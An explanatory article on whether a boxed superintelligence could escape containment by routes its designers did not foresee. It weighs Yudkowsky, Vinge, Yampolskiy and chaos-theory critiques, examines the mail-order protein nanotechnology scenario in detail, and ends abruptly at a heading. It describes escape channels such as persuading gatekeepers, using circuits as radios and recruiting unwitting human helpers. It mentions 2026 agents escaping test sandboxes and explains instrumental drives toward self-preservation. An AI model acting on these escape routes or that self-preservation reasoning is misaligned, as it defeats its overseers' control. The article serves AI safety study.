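# Could a boxed superintelligence find routes to harm that its designers did not foresee?

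## What is claimed, and what a boxed AI is

A boxed AI runs on a system built to limit what it can reach and affect. The box may be a computer with no network connection, a locked room, a rule that the AI may only answer questions, or a combination of these. People have discussed boxing as a way to use very capable AI safely since at least the early 1990s. Critics argue that a superintelligence could reach the outside world in ways its designers had not thought of. Their usual examples are recruiting people online, ordering custom proteins, taking over manufacturing and exploiting physical effects in its own circuits.

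A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field of thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, from the late 1990s, gives a definition of this kind and includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. A program that proves theorems better than any mathematician but has poor social skills is not a superintelligence in this sense. Social skills matter for boxing because several of the supposed ways out involve influencing people.

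Boxing is a form of capability control, which restricts what an AI can do. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, distinguished capability control from motivation selection, which restricts what an AI wants to do. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists the book's other kinds of capability control: incentives for good behaviour, stunting (limiting the AI's abilities or information) and tripwires (tests that shut the system down at signs of trouble).

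Containment by design is the attempt to make an AI safe, whatever its goals, by building limits around it before it runs. The approach is attractive because designers don't need to know how to give the AI good goals or how to find out which goals it has. But the limits have to hold against anything the AI might try.

AI companies today are less strict. They run and test AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, in isolated software environments called sandboxes, but they connect many of the finished products to the internet, email and other software. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares emphasize this in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer the title's question with "They won't." They also claim that boxing would fail even if developers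 tried it, which is a separate claim and harder to establish.

### Channels

A channel is any way the AI can affect something outside its box. Network cables and robot arms are obvious channels, but there may also be channels that nobody intended. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, part of an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, describes a hypothetical AI that gets onto the internet by using its own memory accesses to imitate a mobile phone signal.

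The answers people read are also a channel out of the box. Suppose a machine's only connection to the outside is a screen. If a person reads the text on it and then forms a new belief, builds something, or passes the text to a colleague, the machine's computation has changed the world outside the box. Cutting the network cable reduces the machine's influence but cannot eliminate it while anyone reads the screen and acts on the text.

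It is easy to seal an AI off completely. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. Such an AI is safe but useless, because its builders want cures and inventions from it. They then imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, through whom its owners hope to obtain new technology. If the technology is beyond what people could invent, Alice will have to take many steps that she does not fully understand, in effect acting in the physical world on the AI's behalf.

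The machine in the Alice example could cause harm even if Alice were incorruptible and never opened the box, because she carries out instructions whose consequences she cannot check. Readers often take this for a point about persuasion. Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that a clever enough machine could talk even a suspicious guard into releasing it, but the example does not depend on that.

Arbital's *Boxed AI* describes the difficulty as finding a channel that can't be used to manipulate the operators but still carries information important enough to change large events. One candidate is a machine that reports only whether a pre-specified theorem has a proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. People could perhaps extract that answer safely, but nobody knows how to save the world with it. Saving the world is a very high bar for usefulness. A reliable theorem-checker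 would be very useful to mathematicians and engineers even if it didn't meet that bar, so the trade-off between safety and usefulness is less stark for people with more modest goals. Yudkowsky's reply in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, is that modest uses do not stop somebody else from building a dangerous system a little later. His argument is about competition between developers and leaves open whether a narrow box would contain the AI.

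### The argument

A route is a chain of steps that leads from a channel to a large effect in the world. With that term the claim comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The world offers many routes from a small channel to a large effect.
2. A superintelligence searches for those routes better than its designers do.
3. Designers can block only the routes they foresee and the routes that some general barrier covers.
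4. So some workable route may stay open.

The claim that there are many routes to harm is about the world, not about AI. Yudkowsky makes a strong version of it in *AGI Ruin*, where he writes that "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" would be enough for a sufficiently capable system to build up powers that no longer depend on human infrastructure. He gives no figure for medium bandwidth, but elsewhere in the list he says that "being able to produce outputs that humans look at" would probably be enough. Whether he is right depends on facts such as what a stranger can buy by email, how much physical work machines can do unattended, and how many people would notice something odd and stop it. A route fails if any necessary step fails and has no substitute, so a long list of imaginable routes may contain few that work.

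The oldest argument for the superiority of the machine's search is a comparison by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being locked at home with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within some years of the prisoner's own time. At that ratio, one minute for the masters is nearly two years for the prisoner, and a week is more than nineteen thousand years. Vinge called a mind that is faster than a human's but similar in quality weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would also have different kinds of thoughts, and he doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand dog years, would arrive at any human insight.

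Vinge's comparison shows how hard it is for slow guards to supervise a fast prisoner, but it is weaker as evidence that a way out exists. More time to think does not supply facts missing from the prisoner's data, and a mind that thinks a million times faster than its guards still has to wait for the post, a chemical reaction or a person's reply. Vinge's case therefore depends on whether the house has an exit, because faster thinking can help the prisoner find one but cannot create it.

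Arbital uses the term "cognitive uncontainability" for the designers' inability to hold all of the AI's possible strategies in mind. A general barrier can still stop strategies they haven't thought of. The dozen metres of concrete would do this because every plan needs some channel. The designers' limited foresight therefore matters most for boxes that leave a channel open on purpose, as any useful box must.

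Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred workable routes to harm exist and that designers have a 99 per cent chance of blocking each one, independently of the rest. The chance that they block all hundred is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 per cent. With five hundred routes, it falls below 1 per cent. Because the machine needs only one open route, even a small chance of missing each one makes failure nearly certain when there are enough routes.

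That calculation assumes the routes are independent, which is doubtful. Where many routes share a step, called a chokepoint, guarding that step also blocks routes nobody has listed. If all five hundred routes passed through one chokepoint, a guard with a 99 per cent chance of working would have the same chance of stopping them all. Overlap can also hurt the designers, because one mistaken belief about what their hardware can do leaves open every route that depends on the mistake. The number of routes therefore matters less than how they overlap, which general reasoning about intelligence cannot settle.

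The conclusion is only that a route *may* stay open, which is hard to deny and is also true of bank vaults. Yudkowsky goes further and writes in *AGI Ruin* that "AI-boxing can only work on relatively weak AGIs", where an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can learn as wide a range of things as people can. To show that a route *will* stay open, he needs separate evidence that routes are plentiful and that barriers often fail to block them. He does have a reason to worry more about boxes than about vaults, even if a route only may stay open. A bank that is burgled can install a better vault, but if the first failure of a box kills everyone, nobody can build a second one. Engineers usually come to trust their barriers by seeing them fail and fixing them, and they could not do that here.

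### Why proponents expect a motive

All four steps concern what an AI could do, not whether it would want to do harm. An AI that had a route to harm but no reason to take it would not hurt anyone.

The expectation that the AI would have a motive is a separate premise. It rests on the observation that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach once the machine is switched off. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that AI systems with widely different purposes would come to protect themselves and acquire resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he used the example of a chess player whose goal is good chess, which should try to stay on because it can't play when it is off. The argument doesn't assume that the machine hates people. They matter to it as possible obstacles, or as owners of things it could use. Writers on the subject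 call this pattern instrumental convergence, and usually pair it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky assumes both at the start of *AGI Ruin* and refers doubters elsewhere for the arguments. Some machines might lack the motive even if the claims about routes are true, and Arbital describes a branch of boxing theory that tries to build such machines by designing preferences that give an AI no incentive to leave its box. But containment is supposed to work whatever the AI wants, so anyone judging a box on its own merits has to assume the motive and ask whether the box would hold.

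### How the argument developed

Vinge presented his paper in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He was answering the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and still examine and use their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". In March 2002 Yudkowsky began a series of role-plays in which he played a boxed AI and tried, by text chat, to persuade a human gatekeeper to let him out. His 2008 chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, in a volume edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, contained the scenario of proteins ordered by mail. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published *Thinking inside the box*, which found considerable difficulties even with oracle AI, an AI that may affect the world only by answering questions.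 Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought boxing to a wider public in 2014. Yudkowsky posted *AGI ruin* on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022, and his book with Soares came out in 2025.

These seven judgements are not all independent, because Yudkowsky wrote or took part in four of them and Bostrom wrote or co-wrote two more. Nearly all of them rely on reasoning and analogy. The role-plays were a test of sorts, in which a human played the AI.

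### The cases

Better evidence has to come from particular cases, none of which involves a superintelligence. The 2008 protein scenario is the most fully described route, and each of its steps can be compared with what biology and commerce now allow. It is a lower-bound scenario, meant to show the least a superintelligence could do, so a flaw in it would count against that route but only weakly against others. Suppliers' checks on synthetic DNA orders show how well a safeguard works in practice on a step that different routes share. Automated laboratories and factories help show how much of a route an AI could complete without human labor, and past cases of people acting for an AI, knowingly or not, help indicate how easily it could recruit them.

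Experiments with evolved circuits are a small-scale test of whether a system can find means its designers did not foresee. In those experiments, a process of variation and selection with no understanding of electronics produced designs that used physical effects the experimenters had not accounted for. Researchers who study oracle AI examine whether designers can make a channel narrow enough to be safe but still able to carry useful answers. The escapes of 2026, in which AI agents got out of the environments built to test them, come closest to a direct test of containment, because the sandboxes were real and their builders meant them to hold.

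## Why designers cannot list every method in advance

The simplest form of the argument comes from chess. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its moves exactly. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls this Vingean unpredictability, after Vernor Vinge. It is one cause of cognitive uncontainability.

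Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the observer and the domain. A novice playing a strong chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. For a boxed AI, the relevant domain is the real world.

An agent can also be uncontainable without being smarter than its observers. It may surprise them by searching possibilities that people handle badly, even if it is less competent overall. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms, such as those about evolved circuits, fit this description. Designers may therefore start to miss routes to harm well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

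Noughts and crosses, by contrast, is small enough that people have already searched the whole game. Two players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and many of those are mirror images of one another or end early. People who know the basic strategy can force a draw against a perfect player, so extra intelligence gains nothing. Chess is far too large to search completely, and the real world has even more possibilities.

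Yudkowsky warns that even a machine playing noughts and crosses is a physical object in the real world. If it could use its transistors as a radio and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent, it would have more options than the nine squares on the board. Containment by design is an attempt to make an AI's real options as few as they appear to be in that game. Designers can easily list the permitted outputs, but the list does not rule out unintended channels or limit what people do with the answers they read.

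### Facts the designers lack

In the chess case, the observer knows all the rules but fails to work out their consequences. In strong cognitive uncontainability, the agent also knows facts that the observer does not. Yudkowsky's example is a person in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. That person could understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a good plan without an explanation or a working model. A related entry, *Strong uncontainability*, names some of the missing facts, such as how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. Without such facts, someone who happened to imagine the exact blueprint would have no reason to expect it to cool anything.

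This matters for any box that relies on people to review its output. A chess player who overlooked a sacrifice usually sees the point once somebody plays out the next few moves, and a reviewer may likewise recognise a dangerous plan that he would never have invented. But seeing a strongly uncontainable agent's plan is not enough to recognise the danger. Reviewers can still refuse every plan they don't understand, as the 11th-century householder could have refused to build the machine, but they would then also refuse most of the inventions that the box's owners wanted. This policy also fails if each step looks familiar and harmless but the plan's effect depends on a fact the reviewers don't know.

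But the air-conditioner example leaves out equipment. A modern engineer sent back to the 11th century would know how an air conditioner works but couldn't make one, because nobody there could supply electricity or a sealed compressor. Better knowledge gives an agent a new strategy only if the means to carry it out exist or can be made. A superintelligence today would find far more equipment in the world than that engineer, but how much of it a boxed one could use is an empirical question.

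*Strong uncontainability* gives two reasons to expect such gaps in human knowledge. The first is that some domains are rich and poorly understood, such as human psychology, where people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another. The second is that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the methods of the 20th, even though they had the same kind of brain as people in the 20th. It would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the relevant laws.

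The historical comparison is weaker in the best-measured parts of science, because physicists and chemists now have many precise, tested laws of nature, while people in the 10th century had few. But an agent would not need to discover a new law, only a consequence of known laws that people had missed. People who know the rules of chess often overlook their consequences.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the chess case into a formal claim. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof for superintelligence is by contradiction:

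1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction, so it is compatible with a person who predicts 99 decisions out of 100. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible and that the proof only points to a general limit on how good such prediction can get.

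The second and third steps need qualifications. A person with a copy of Deep Blue could run it and play its moves without being any good at chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this by saying that the makers of a superhuman chess program give up predicting its exact moves "without machine aid". This exception helps designers of a box little, because a copy that predicts a superintelligence perfectly is itself a superintelligence and needs a box too. The third step also ignores the domain. A person of ordinary intelligence can predict that a superintelligent player of noughts and crosses will block a line of two when it has no winning move of its own. The proof works best for hard decisions in rich domains, where matching the decision would take the same ability.

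Even a repaired proof is about actions, and people can often predict a result without predicting the actions that lead to it. In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport. He can predict that they will arrive without knowing which turns the friend will take. Deep Blue's programmers likewise expected it to win without knowing how. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, someone considering a very intelligent program is usually less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome.

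Pessimists may be right to expect a very capable machine that wants to get out to escape by some path they can't name, but that depends on how much the box handicaps it. Chess programmers could be confident of winning because the two sides start with equal pieces and a win is within reach. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, an essay on the limits of intelligence, pointed out that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average one who received enough extra stones. A box is an attempt to impose a handicap of that kind, and people can't tell whether it is large enough just from knowing that the machine is more capable than its guards.

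Being unable to predict a machine's moves doesn't show that it can get past its barriers either. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player may choose among several equally good squares, so its opponent can't predict the choice but can still force a draw. Similarly, if every road to the airport crosses one closed bridge, a passenger can predict that the car won't arrive without predicting any of its turns. The passenger will be wrong if the driver knows about a ferry. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, though safer AI remains possible. His conclusion also requires that some of the unpredictable actions can get past every barrier, which his proof does not establish. The proof doesn't rely on the computability theorem on containment, a separate result about what one program can determine about another.

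### The odds of foreseeing every route

In the earlier illustration, designers had a 99 per cent chance of blocking each route. If they have a 95 per cent chance of foreseeing each one, again independently, their chance of foreseeing every workable route is about 60 per cent when there are 10 and about 0.6 per cent when there are 100. With 100 routes, they would miss five on average, leaving those for the machine to find.

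This example assumes that every route works, but many routes that people imagine would not. Suppose a plan has five necessary steps, and each independently has an even chance of being possible. The whole plan then works with probability 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 per cent. If designers again have a 95 per cent chance of foreseeing each plan, the chance that at least one of 100 such plans works and goes unforeseen is about 14 per cent. With 1,000 plans, it is about 79 per cent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many separate plans exist, and nobody has a good way to count them.

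A capable planner can also switch methods when a step fails instead of abandoning the plan. Suppose each of the five steps can be done by either of two methods, each with an independent even chance of working. Each step then succeeds three times in four, and the plan works about 24 per cent of the time. With three methods for each step, the figure is about 51 per cent. Sceptics who multiply small probabilities along one fixed chain leave out these substitutes. Proponents can overestimate the chance of success by counting two routes as independent when both depend on the same doubtful step.

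Designers have the best chance of covering every route when many routes share a step. Suppose 90 of 100 workable routes pass through one shared step, and a guard there never fails. The designers need to foresee only the other 10, and their chance of covering every route rises from 0.6 per cent to 60 per cent. If the guard has only a 90 per cent chance of holding, their chance is still about 54 per cent.

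It is hard to know whether a step really is a chokepoint. The claim that 90 routes need it includes routes nobody has listed, and an agent that knows more than the designers may know a substitute for the step. The claim is safest when there is a general reason for it, such as that every route needs some channel. A claim that a certain purchase or human helper is indispensable depends on the state of industry, which changes.

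Designers have almost no chance of foreseeing a route that depends on a fact nobody knows, however hard they work. They can only hope that a general barrier covers it or that no such route exists. The figure of 95 per cent is therefore also misleading if it is taken to mean that more care could raise it to 99.

### Whether the argument has any limit

Critics object that an appeal to unknown methods could justify fear of anything sufficiently mysterious. Whenever a critic shows that one route fails, a proponent can answer that a superintelligence would find another. In a contribution to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, one writer compares superintelligence to Superman. People will build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, each with its own technology, but they will almost certainly never meet Superman, because he is a product of human imagination rather than of any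 understanding of how things work. The writer thinks people make the same kind of mistake when they treat "intelligence" as one global quantity.

The objection succeeds against the claim that a superintelligence could do anything. Yudkowsky's concept is narrower, because an agent may be strongly uncontainable in one domain and not in another. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of chemistry, whose rules are known so precisely that people can be confident no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. The entry also cites the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations, as weak evidence against undiscovered physics that would allow travel faster than light. Such travel would make the absence of visitors even harder to explain. Yampolskiy quotes a similar point from the physicist Michael Nielsen, that the laws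 of physics at least let people exclude some possibilities.

Failed routes can also count as evidence, if proponents accept them. Suppose investigators test proposed routes one at a time and start by treating every possible share of working routes, from none to all, as equally likely. Before any test, the probability that at least one of the next 100 proposals will work is about 99 per cent. It falls to about 83 per cent after 20 failures and no successes, and to about 9 per cent after 1,000 failures. A few refuted proposals should therefore change a reasonable person's mind only a little, while a long record of failure should change it a lot. The calculation assumes that the untested proposals resemble the tested ones. Proponents deny this, since people thought of the tested ones and a superintelligence would think of the others. But if they deny any resemblance, no human test could ever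 count against their view, and the critics' complaint is fair.

*Strong uncontainability* asks what the highest reasonable probability is, under the best conditions, that people have contained an AI in a sandbox with no rich output channels, and whether it is "more like 20% or 80%". It leaves the question open. Even 80% would mean a one-in-five chance of failure, which no engineer would accept where a failure could kill everyone. But anyone who proposes a number has to defend it with facts about the particular box, and the mere possibility of unknown methods is not a reason to choose 20% over 80%.

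### Chaos and missing data

A second objection is that physics may limit what a superintelligence can predict. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that no amount of intelligence would make some things people care about predictable. They rely mainly on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially until they make the forecast useless. Weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about 10 days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Better instruments and more computing power extend this limit only slowly.

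Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces it has grown about 244 million times, so an uncertainty that started at the size of an atom is as large as the disks. Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

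The same two writers applied the point to boxed AI in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). They describe a story they know only from conversation, in which a boxed AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a long chain of events that ends with factories that can kill everyone. They call the story ridiculous because some event in the chain will depend on something no mind could have predicted. They also argue that chaos in the brain makes people harder to manipulate. Where the brain behaves chaotically, even a very accurate simulation of someone's neurons would stop matching it within about a second, so an AI could not reliably choose its words by testing them on a simulated listener.

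Missing data would limit prediction even without chaos. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that uncertainty accumulates as a forecast looks further ahead, and that beyond some point more computing power does not help. A boxed AI may also need measurements that nobody has made, which is why it matters so much to the protein scenario whether physical experiments are required.

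These arguments do rule out the tone-of-voice story, or any other plan that fixes a long series of accidents in advance. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that the story is not central for many people who worry about AI. Their opponents reply that an agent can steer events without predicting them fully, and Heninger's own pinball example supports this. Good players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that return it to them, so they score heavily while avoiding the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* added that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another, so a player who reacts quickly enough needs to predict only the next moment.

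Physicists have shown that chaos can make a system easier to steer. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating patterns of motion, all of them unstable. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) describes a method for choosing a desirable pattern, waiting until the system comes close to it, and then making small adjustments to keep it there. The controller needs measurements of the system but not the equations that govern it. In the paper's computer example, the wait was longer when only smaller adjustments were allowed, and random noise sometimes knocked the system out of the pattern, so the controller had to wait again.

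The forum essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies more broadly that the chaos objection would also rule out human planning, yet people carry out plans in the same chaotic world. For chaos to stop a superintelligence from planning better than people do, humans would have to have found nearly all the predictable structure in the world already, and according to the essay, there is no reason to believe that. There is some evidence against it in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), which cites a forecasting tournament where the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Most people evidently predict less well than is possible. The paper agrees that no AI could make a single plan covering every contingency, but argues that it wouldn't need one if it could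 adapt faster than its opponents, as expert players do in games they cannot solve from the first move.

The reply about steering is weaker for a boxed AI than for a free one, because steering requires the agent to see what happened and act again. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter accepted that chaotic systems can be steered, but only with continued intervention, because a system that loses contact with its controller stops doing what the controller wanted. An AI that gives one answer and then shuts down never learns what its answer did, but an AI that advises someone over several months and hears how each step went has much of the feedback it needs.

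A single answer can also describe a device or procedure that adjusts to conditions the system did not predict. The designer of a thermostat doesn't have to predict the weather or stay in the house, because the thermostat measures the temperature and responds. Instructions for a person to measure something and adjust it work the same way. Limiting the number of messages therefore helps most when the messages are also too simple to describe such a device or procedure. The people outside can also observe and respond. Another commenter in the same discussion noted that controllers who watch a system closely can undo a small interference with much less intelligence than it took to plan it. To do so, they must notice the interference and still be able to act.

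## The mail-order protein scenario

Yudkowsky (2006) described the best-known example of an unforeseen route to harm in a draft chapter dated 31 August, which Oxford University Press published two years later in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In this scenario, an AI with internet access works out how to predict the shapes of proteins. It designs new proteins, orders them from commercial firms and gets a person who doesn't know their purpose to combine them. This produces a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build a better one. It repeats the process until it has molecular nanotechnology, which means machines that build things by placing individual atoms or molecules and that can copy themselves.

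The story is meant to show how an AI that can only send messages could still have a large effect, though many people think such an AI is harmless because messages don't move matter. The firm and the helper do the physical work, and the AI supplies only information. A strictly boxed AI would also need someone who reads its answers to place the order or connect it to the internet.

Yudkowsky (2008) offered the story as a guess. He imagined the whole process might take about a week once the AI could predict how proteins fold. Like Vinge, he assumed a mind a million times faster than a person's. He supposed that even he would find a better way with that much time to think. He wrote, "I don't know. I'm not that smart," after suggesting a few possible improvements.

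He compared the method to breaking into a computer by chaining weaknesses. One flaw may give an intruder very little control, but several used together can give control of the whole machine. If one path is blocked, the intruder tries another. Similarly, the AI doesn't need any single powerful tool at the start. The comparison is weaker when it comes to failed attempts, because an intruder can often test a software flaw in seconds and try again, while a failed delivery or mixture wastes days and leaves a witness.

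### Rapid infrastructure

Yudkowsky calls what the AI gains "rapid infrastructure", meaning a way to change the physical world quickly and on a large scale. An AI that thinks very fast but relies on people must wait for them to build and deliver things. Once it has rapid infrastructure, events can move as fast as it thinks.

He chose molecular nanotechnology as the example because very small machines can work very quickly and could copy themselves from atoms, which are a ready supply of identical parts. If the machines doubled in number every hour, one would become about 17 million in a day. A week of doubling would require more machines than the Earth has atoms, so materials or energy would run out well before then. If copying is possible at all, the difficult part is therefore building the first machine that works.

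Building infrastructure quickly would also let the AI do without people. Today's AI systems depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair computers. An AI that killed those people without replacing their work would soon stop running. An AI that relied on existing industry would have to keep much of it going, whereas one with self-copying machines could replace it.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter gives another reason to consider such powerful technology, which is that designers can expose flaws in an AI's goals by assuming it could do practically anything, as if it had magic. An AI with good goals would remain safe even then. But a box can't pass this test, because it works only if there is something the AI can't do. Anyone judging a box therefore needs evidence of what a superintelligence could actually do.

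### The 2022 and 2025 versions

Yudkowsky told the story again in *AGI Ruin*, this time calling it his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. He meant that such an AI could do at least this much, not that it would use this method. Similarly, someone might argue that a traveller can cross a river because she could at least swim, while expecting her to look for a bridge.

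The 2022 version no longer says the process would take a week, but it describes how the scenario ends. The first machines build others that resemble bacteria, consist of diamond-like material and copy themselves using sunlight and air. These spread around the world and kill everyone at almost the same moment. Yudkowsky had also become more confident. In 2008 he described a possibility he had thought of, but in 2022 he wrote that a sufficiently capable system "will not find it difficult" to gain overwhelming power through a modest channel.

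The extra detail gave critics more to attack. In 2023, the computational physicist who writes as titotal searched for the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" and found no scientific paper that used it. The earliest use he found was a tweet by Yudkowsky from September 2021. One reader defended the phrase as shorthand for combining biology with materials that only industry can make now, such as carbon nanotubes. On that reading, the scenario doesn't depend on diamond, but it becomes harder to test.

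By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares treated the example as optional. They put their discussion of nanotechnology in the online *Resources for Chapter 6* ("We'd Lose") of their book. The discussion, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, is mostly about what physics allows and doesn't retell the mail-order story. They guess that a superintelligence would find some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, but say this guess "isn't critical to the argument". The AI in the book's takeover story has no general ability to build things atom by atom.

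That change is consistent with calling the scenario a lower bound, since its author never claimed that an AI would have to use this method. But *AGI Ruin* also says that he usually uses nanotechnology as his concrete example because people have analysed it in detail and the results are "sufficient to carry the point". If nanotechnology is optional, the claim that an AI could take over quickly and without human labour needs other support.

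### Cells as working machines

The case for feasibility starts with living things, which show that physics allows self-copying molecular machines. Algae are solar-powered machines about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that many strains double in number in ten to twenty hours. Every cell contains ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and assemble the proteins they specify. A protein called kinesin carries cargo along fibres inside cells, taking up to 200 steps a second. Proteins can also help make things that aren't protein, such as the mineral in bone.

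Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that engineers could improve on biology, because protein is a weak building material. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond, and may be hundreds of times weaker. They think evolution used weak materials because a protein often still works after a random change, which lets natural selection improve it in small steps. Evolution is also bad at making several changes at once, while an engineer can plan them together. If five gene variants are useful only in combination, and each occurs independently in a tenth of a population, only one organism in 100,000 has all five.

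Two researchers estimated what stronger materials could do. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Eric Drexler analysed machines that would build by moving atoms directly into place (mechanosynthesis). He often chose a design because it was easy to analyse, even if a better one probably existed, so his computers used sliding rods instead of electricity. In 1998 Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell that would carry oxygen in a tiny diamond pressure vessel. He calculated that the vessel could withstand 100,000 atmospheres, but designed it to operate at only 1,000. Even at that pressure, he found, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. If the calculations are right, these results are lower bounds on what the best possible technology could do.

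The calculations describe how a machine would perform once it existed. They give much less information about how to make one, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that building such a blood cell "is another matter entirely". Living cells show that a self-copying machine can run, but they run in water with a supply of nutrients, and every known cell came from an earlier cell. They therefore don't show that someone could start such a machine by mixing parts from a supplier.

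An estimate built from cautious assumptions can also fail to be a bound. Freitas calculated how fast self-copying machines could multiply if they lived on sunlight and air. Yudkowsky and Soares note in a footnote that some of his assumptions made the machines too slow and others made them too fast, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. In their view, the shortest time for such machines to consume all living things could be anything from three hours to thirty days. Similarly, the mail-order story is a lower bound only if every step in it is known to be possible.

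### Protein folding

Early critics of the scenario focused on its first step, predicting how a protein folds. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. In 2008 nobody could reliably predict that shape from the amino acid sequence, and some critics doubted that even a superintelligence could do it without enormous computers.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then built AlphaFold 2, which is far from a superintelligence but predicts most protein shapes accurately. In July 2022, DeepMind published predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, almost every protein known (Fortune, 2022). *AGI Ruin* points out that critics now raise this objection less often.

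Yudkowsky developed the point in a comment under *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, a 2023 post that argues against his scenario. He recalled that in 2008 he had thought protein folding was the hardest step. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could solve it for proteins chosen to fold predictably, but AlphaFold succeeded with natural proteins, which were not chosen that way. In his view, people who now say that reasoning cannot replace experiments on nanomachines would have wrongly said the same about folding.

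This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a scientific problem is beyond AI, but it is weaker evidence about the later steps of the scenario. AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein structures that experimenters had measured over decades, and it also compares related proteins from different species. It shows that an AI can learn a great deal from existing measurements, but no such measurements exist for machines that have never been built.

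*A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* also objects that, in standard mathematical models, predicting how an arbitrary protein chain folds is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Life uses only a small, orderly subset of the possible sequences, so AlphaFold's success with natural proteins doesn't show that folding is easy to predict in general. The objection is correct, but an AI that designs its own proteins doesn't have to solve the general problem, because it can discard any design whose shape it can't predict.

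Protein designers have since shown that the sceptics of 2008 were wrong about much of the first step. *Protein engineering*, a 2026 status report, notes that researchers could design useful new proteins without first calculating every physical force and folding pathway. *Generative Protein Design*, a review from the same year, reports that people can now design proteins that bind to a target, carry signals, speed up reactions or assemble into ordered structures.

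Designing proteins that move is still difficult. *The fusion of artificial intelligence and omics* reports that AlphaFold has "largely solved" the folding problem but compares its output to a still image. A molecular machine must make its shape changes in the right order, often with other parts attached. *Protein Design Enters the Artificial Intelligence Era* reports that current methods work poorly for proteins that switch between several shapes, and that simulating all the motions of a large complex takes too much computing power. A tool that designs good static parts may therefore fail to design a working machine.

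Designers also still need laboratories to find out which designs work. In *Applications and limitations of AI tools in enzyme design*, Teijeiro‐Juiz, Egeler and colleagues (2026) name the need to test thousands of computer designs as one of the main bottlenecks in enzyme design. *De novo protein design* explains part of the reason: the main public data collection consists mostly of proteins that folded successfully, so AI models are trained on few examples of failure. Many design programs also check their results with a structure predictor, and a design may pass this check but fail in a test tube. A superintelligence might overcome these problems, but AlphaFold's success does not show that it could do so without new measurements.

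### What happened when people tried to build with atoms

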